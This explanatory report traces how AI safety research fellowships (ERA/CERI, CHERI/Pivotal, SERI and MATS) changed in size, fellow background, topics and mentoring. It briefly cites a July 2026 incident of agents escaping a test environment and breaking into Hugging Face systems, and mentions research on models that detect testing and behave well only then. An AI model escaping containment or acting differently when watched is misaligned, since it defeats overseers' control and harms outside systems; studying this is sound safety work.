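Biology later returned as a narrower topic. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme, run with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, on biological threats that advances in AI could make worse. The hub was taking applications for a summer 2026 round, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*. No equivalent programme on nuclear weapons or climate change has been found.

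### Older fellows, and winter programmes

ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* names 30 people, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* names 24, the same number as CERI had in 2022.

| Cambridge fellows | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Technical AI governance | No such category | 9 | 8 |
| AI governance | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Other subjects | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for 2022 cover only the 21 fellows who presented their work. Technical governance means the technical side of making and enforcing rules, such as remotely checking what a data centre uses its chips for.

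The number of fellows on AI has quadrupled since 2022, but fewer than a third of them are in the technical safety group, where most alignment research would be. The groups are loosely defined, however, and in 2026 the technical governance group included both a test for hidden goals in AI models and a project on British labour policy.

Some of the research has changed because the technology and the law have. In 2026 Nicholas Grabar was trying to determine from a model's internal states whether it detects that it is being tested, since such a model could behave well only during tests. In 2022 Somsubhro Bagchi was studying a draft of the EU's AI Act, and in 2026 Prakriti Bandhan was working out how much risk companies may accept under the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models.

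The fellows have changed even more. More than 60 per cent of CERI's fellows in 2022 were undergraduates, but only three of the 24 biographies for 2026 describe the fellow as one, though two others are finishing engineering degrees that may be first degrees. One fellow had spent a decade at Google and another had advised the office of Spain's prime minister. Jazon Szabo had a PhD in alignment and had already completed two technical fellowships, including MATS, so ERA is no longer only a first step into the field.

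This weakens the original argument that students are the easiest people to influence. Someone leaving Google after ten years may be making a larger change than a student who was already planning to work on AI safety. She can also contribute sooner, but she probably has savings and contacts, so she may need the fellowship less.

The timing also favours older applicants, because ERA now runs programmes in winter, when most undergraduates have classes. One was scheduled for 2 February to 27 March 2026, according to *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a listing for people in effective altruism. The next will run for ten weeks from 18 January 2027. CERI had particularly encouraged undergraduates, whereas the invitation for 2027 is to "researchers and entrepreneurs, including PhD students", though the only formal requirement is to be at least 18.

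ERA argues that the next two to three years could be critical, and cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If ERA is right, it makes sense to prefer people who can do useful research next year over those who might do so in ten years. After the fellowship, ERA offers its best fellows funded full-time positions of at least six months, which gives them more time to finish a project than the 2022 fellows had.

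### Geneva, then London

After one mostly remote summer, CHERI held its 2023 fellowship in person in Geneva from 3 July to 27 August. It was particularly keen on governance projects because it had close connections with policy organisations, but it also expected several fellows to do technical work.

CHERI's short meetings had scored well for contacts in the 2022 survey, though less well for enjoyment. CHERI does not seem to have explained publicly why it moved to the more expensive format. One advantage was that governance fellows could meet Geneva's policy organisations.

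By April 2024 CHERI had become Pivotal Research, and its fellowship was a nine-week programme in London. EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* entry describes its subject as global catastrophic risks, "particularly those related to advanced artificial intelligence and biotechnology". Pivotal later advertised the fellowship simply as mentored AI safety research.

The same entry collects forum posts connected with the programme. They give a rough idea of how its research changed, though the collection is small and some of the writers may not have been fellows. One of the four research posts from the summer of 2021 was about AI, specifically the ethics of aligning it with human values. The three from 2023 were about settling space, governing it, and the "long reflection" (a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible). All three from 2024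 were about AI policy, including whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence.

Pivotal also expanded beyond the summer. In November 2024 it announced a fellowship for the first quarter of 2025, about a year before ERA's 2026 winter programme.

### Stanford keeps all four risks

By 2025 SERI was accepting only Stanford students, as it had in 2020. It is unclear whether it made the change in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The 2026 programme required fellows to work full time on campus and present a poster at the end. It gave them a workspace, weekly seminars and a mentor.

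SERI still listed nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change as examples of risks fellows could study. Its stipend was $8,000 for ten weeks, $500 more than in 2020. The university's application system showed 164 active applications for SERI places that summer, about half as many as SERI received when it recruited internationally in 2022. That is a lot for one university, and more than CHERI received in 2022 from everywhere it advertised.

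SERI probably stayed broad because it is a university programme for Stanford students and can draw on professors in any subject. ERA and Pivotal recruit internationally and try to place people in a particular field, so they have more reason to focus on fields with more jobs.

### The alignment programme that began at SERI

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) was formerly called SERI MATS. Its fourth round was in summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. Participants took an online course in June, did research in Berkeley from 10 July to 1 September, and could then apply to continue for several months.

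MATS's documented links with the summer fellowships are mostly informal. ERA passed some of its applicants on to MATS in 2023. Jeffrey Ladish, who had mentored Pranav Gade at CERI, was one of MATS's new mentors in summer 2023. Many MATS scholars applied for further money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also supported SERI and CHERI. The sources found do not identify anyone who organised both MATS and SERI's summer fellowship, or any grant or fiscal sponsor that the two shared.

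Unlike CERI, which chose fellows before mentors, MATS began by choosing established alignment researchers as mentors and gave each a number of places. Most mentors set applicants difficult questions or tasks in the mentor's own area. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for the course, and 60 continued to the research stage. One mentor took nobody because no applicant was good enough.

MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because its mentors had so little time. Each mentor had four scholars on average, while CERI had more mentors than fellows. Taking a chance on newcomers, as CHERI did, would have used scarce mentor time at MATS. About 30 per cent of MATS scholars were students, and 13 per cent already had a PhD.

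Scholars also had less say over their projects than CERI's fellows seem to have had. About a quarter had complete control over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or took an assigned project, and the rest were in between.

Scholars may hide difficulties from a mentor who will decide whether they can continue, a problem that ERA's managers could not avoid. Rocket and colleagues describe MATS's solution, which was to hire coaches who did not share what they heard with anyone assessing the scholars. Forty-nine of the 60 scholars saw a coach at least once, but ten people used half of all the hours. Scholars valued the coaching at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few found it extremely useful and most moderately useful.

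MATS also asked mentors about their scholars, which the joint survey of 2022 had not done. Mentors rated how enthusiastic they were about each scholar continuing the research, and gave 94 per cent of scholars at least 7 out of 10. But mentors had chosen most of these scholars themselves and had benefited from their work.
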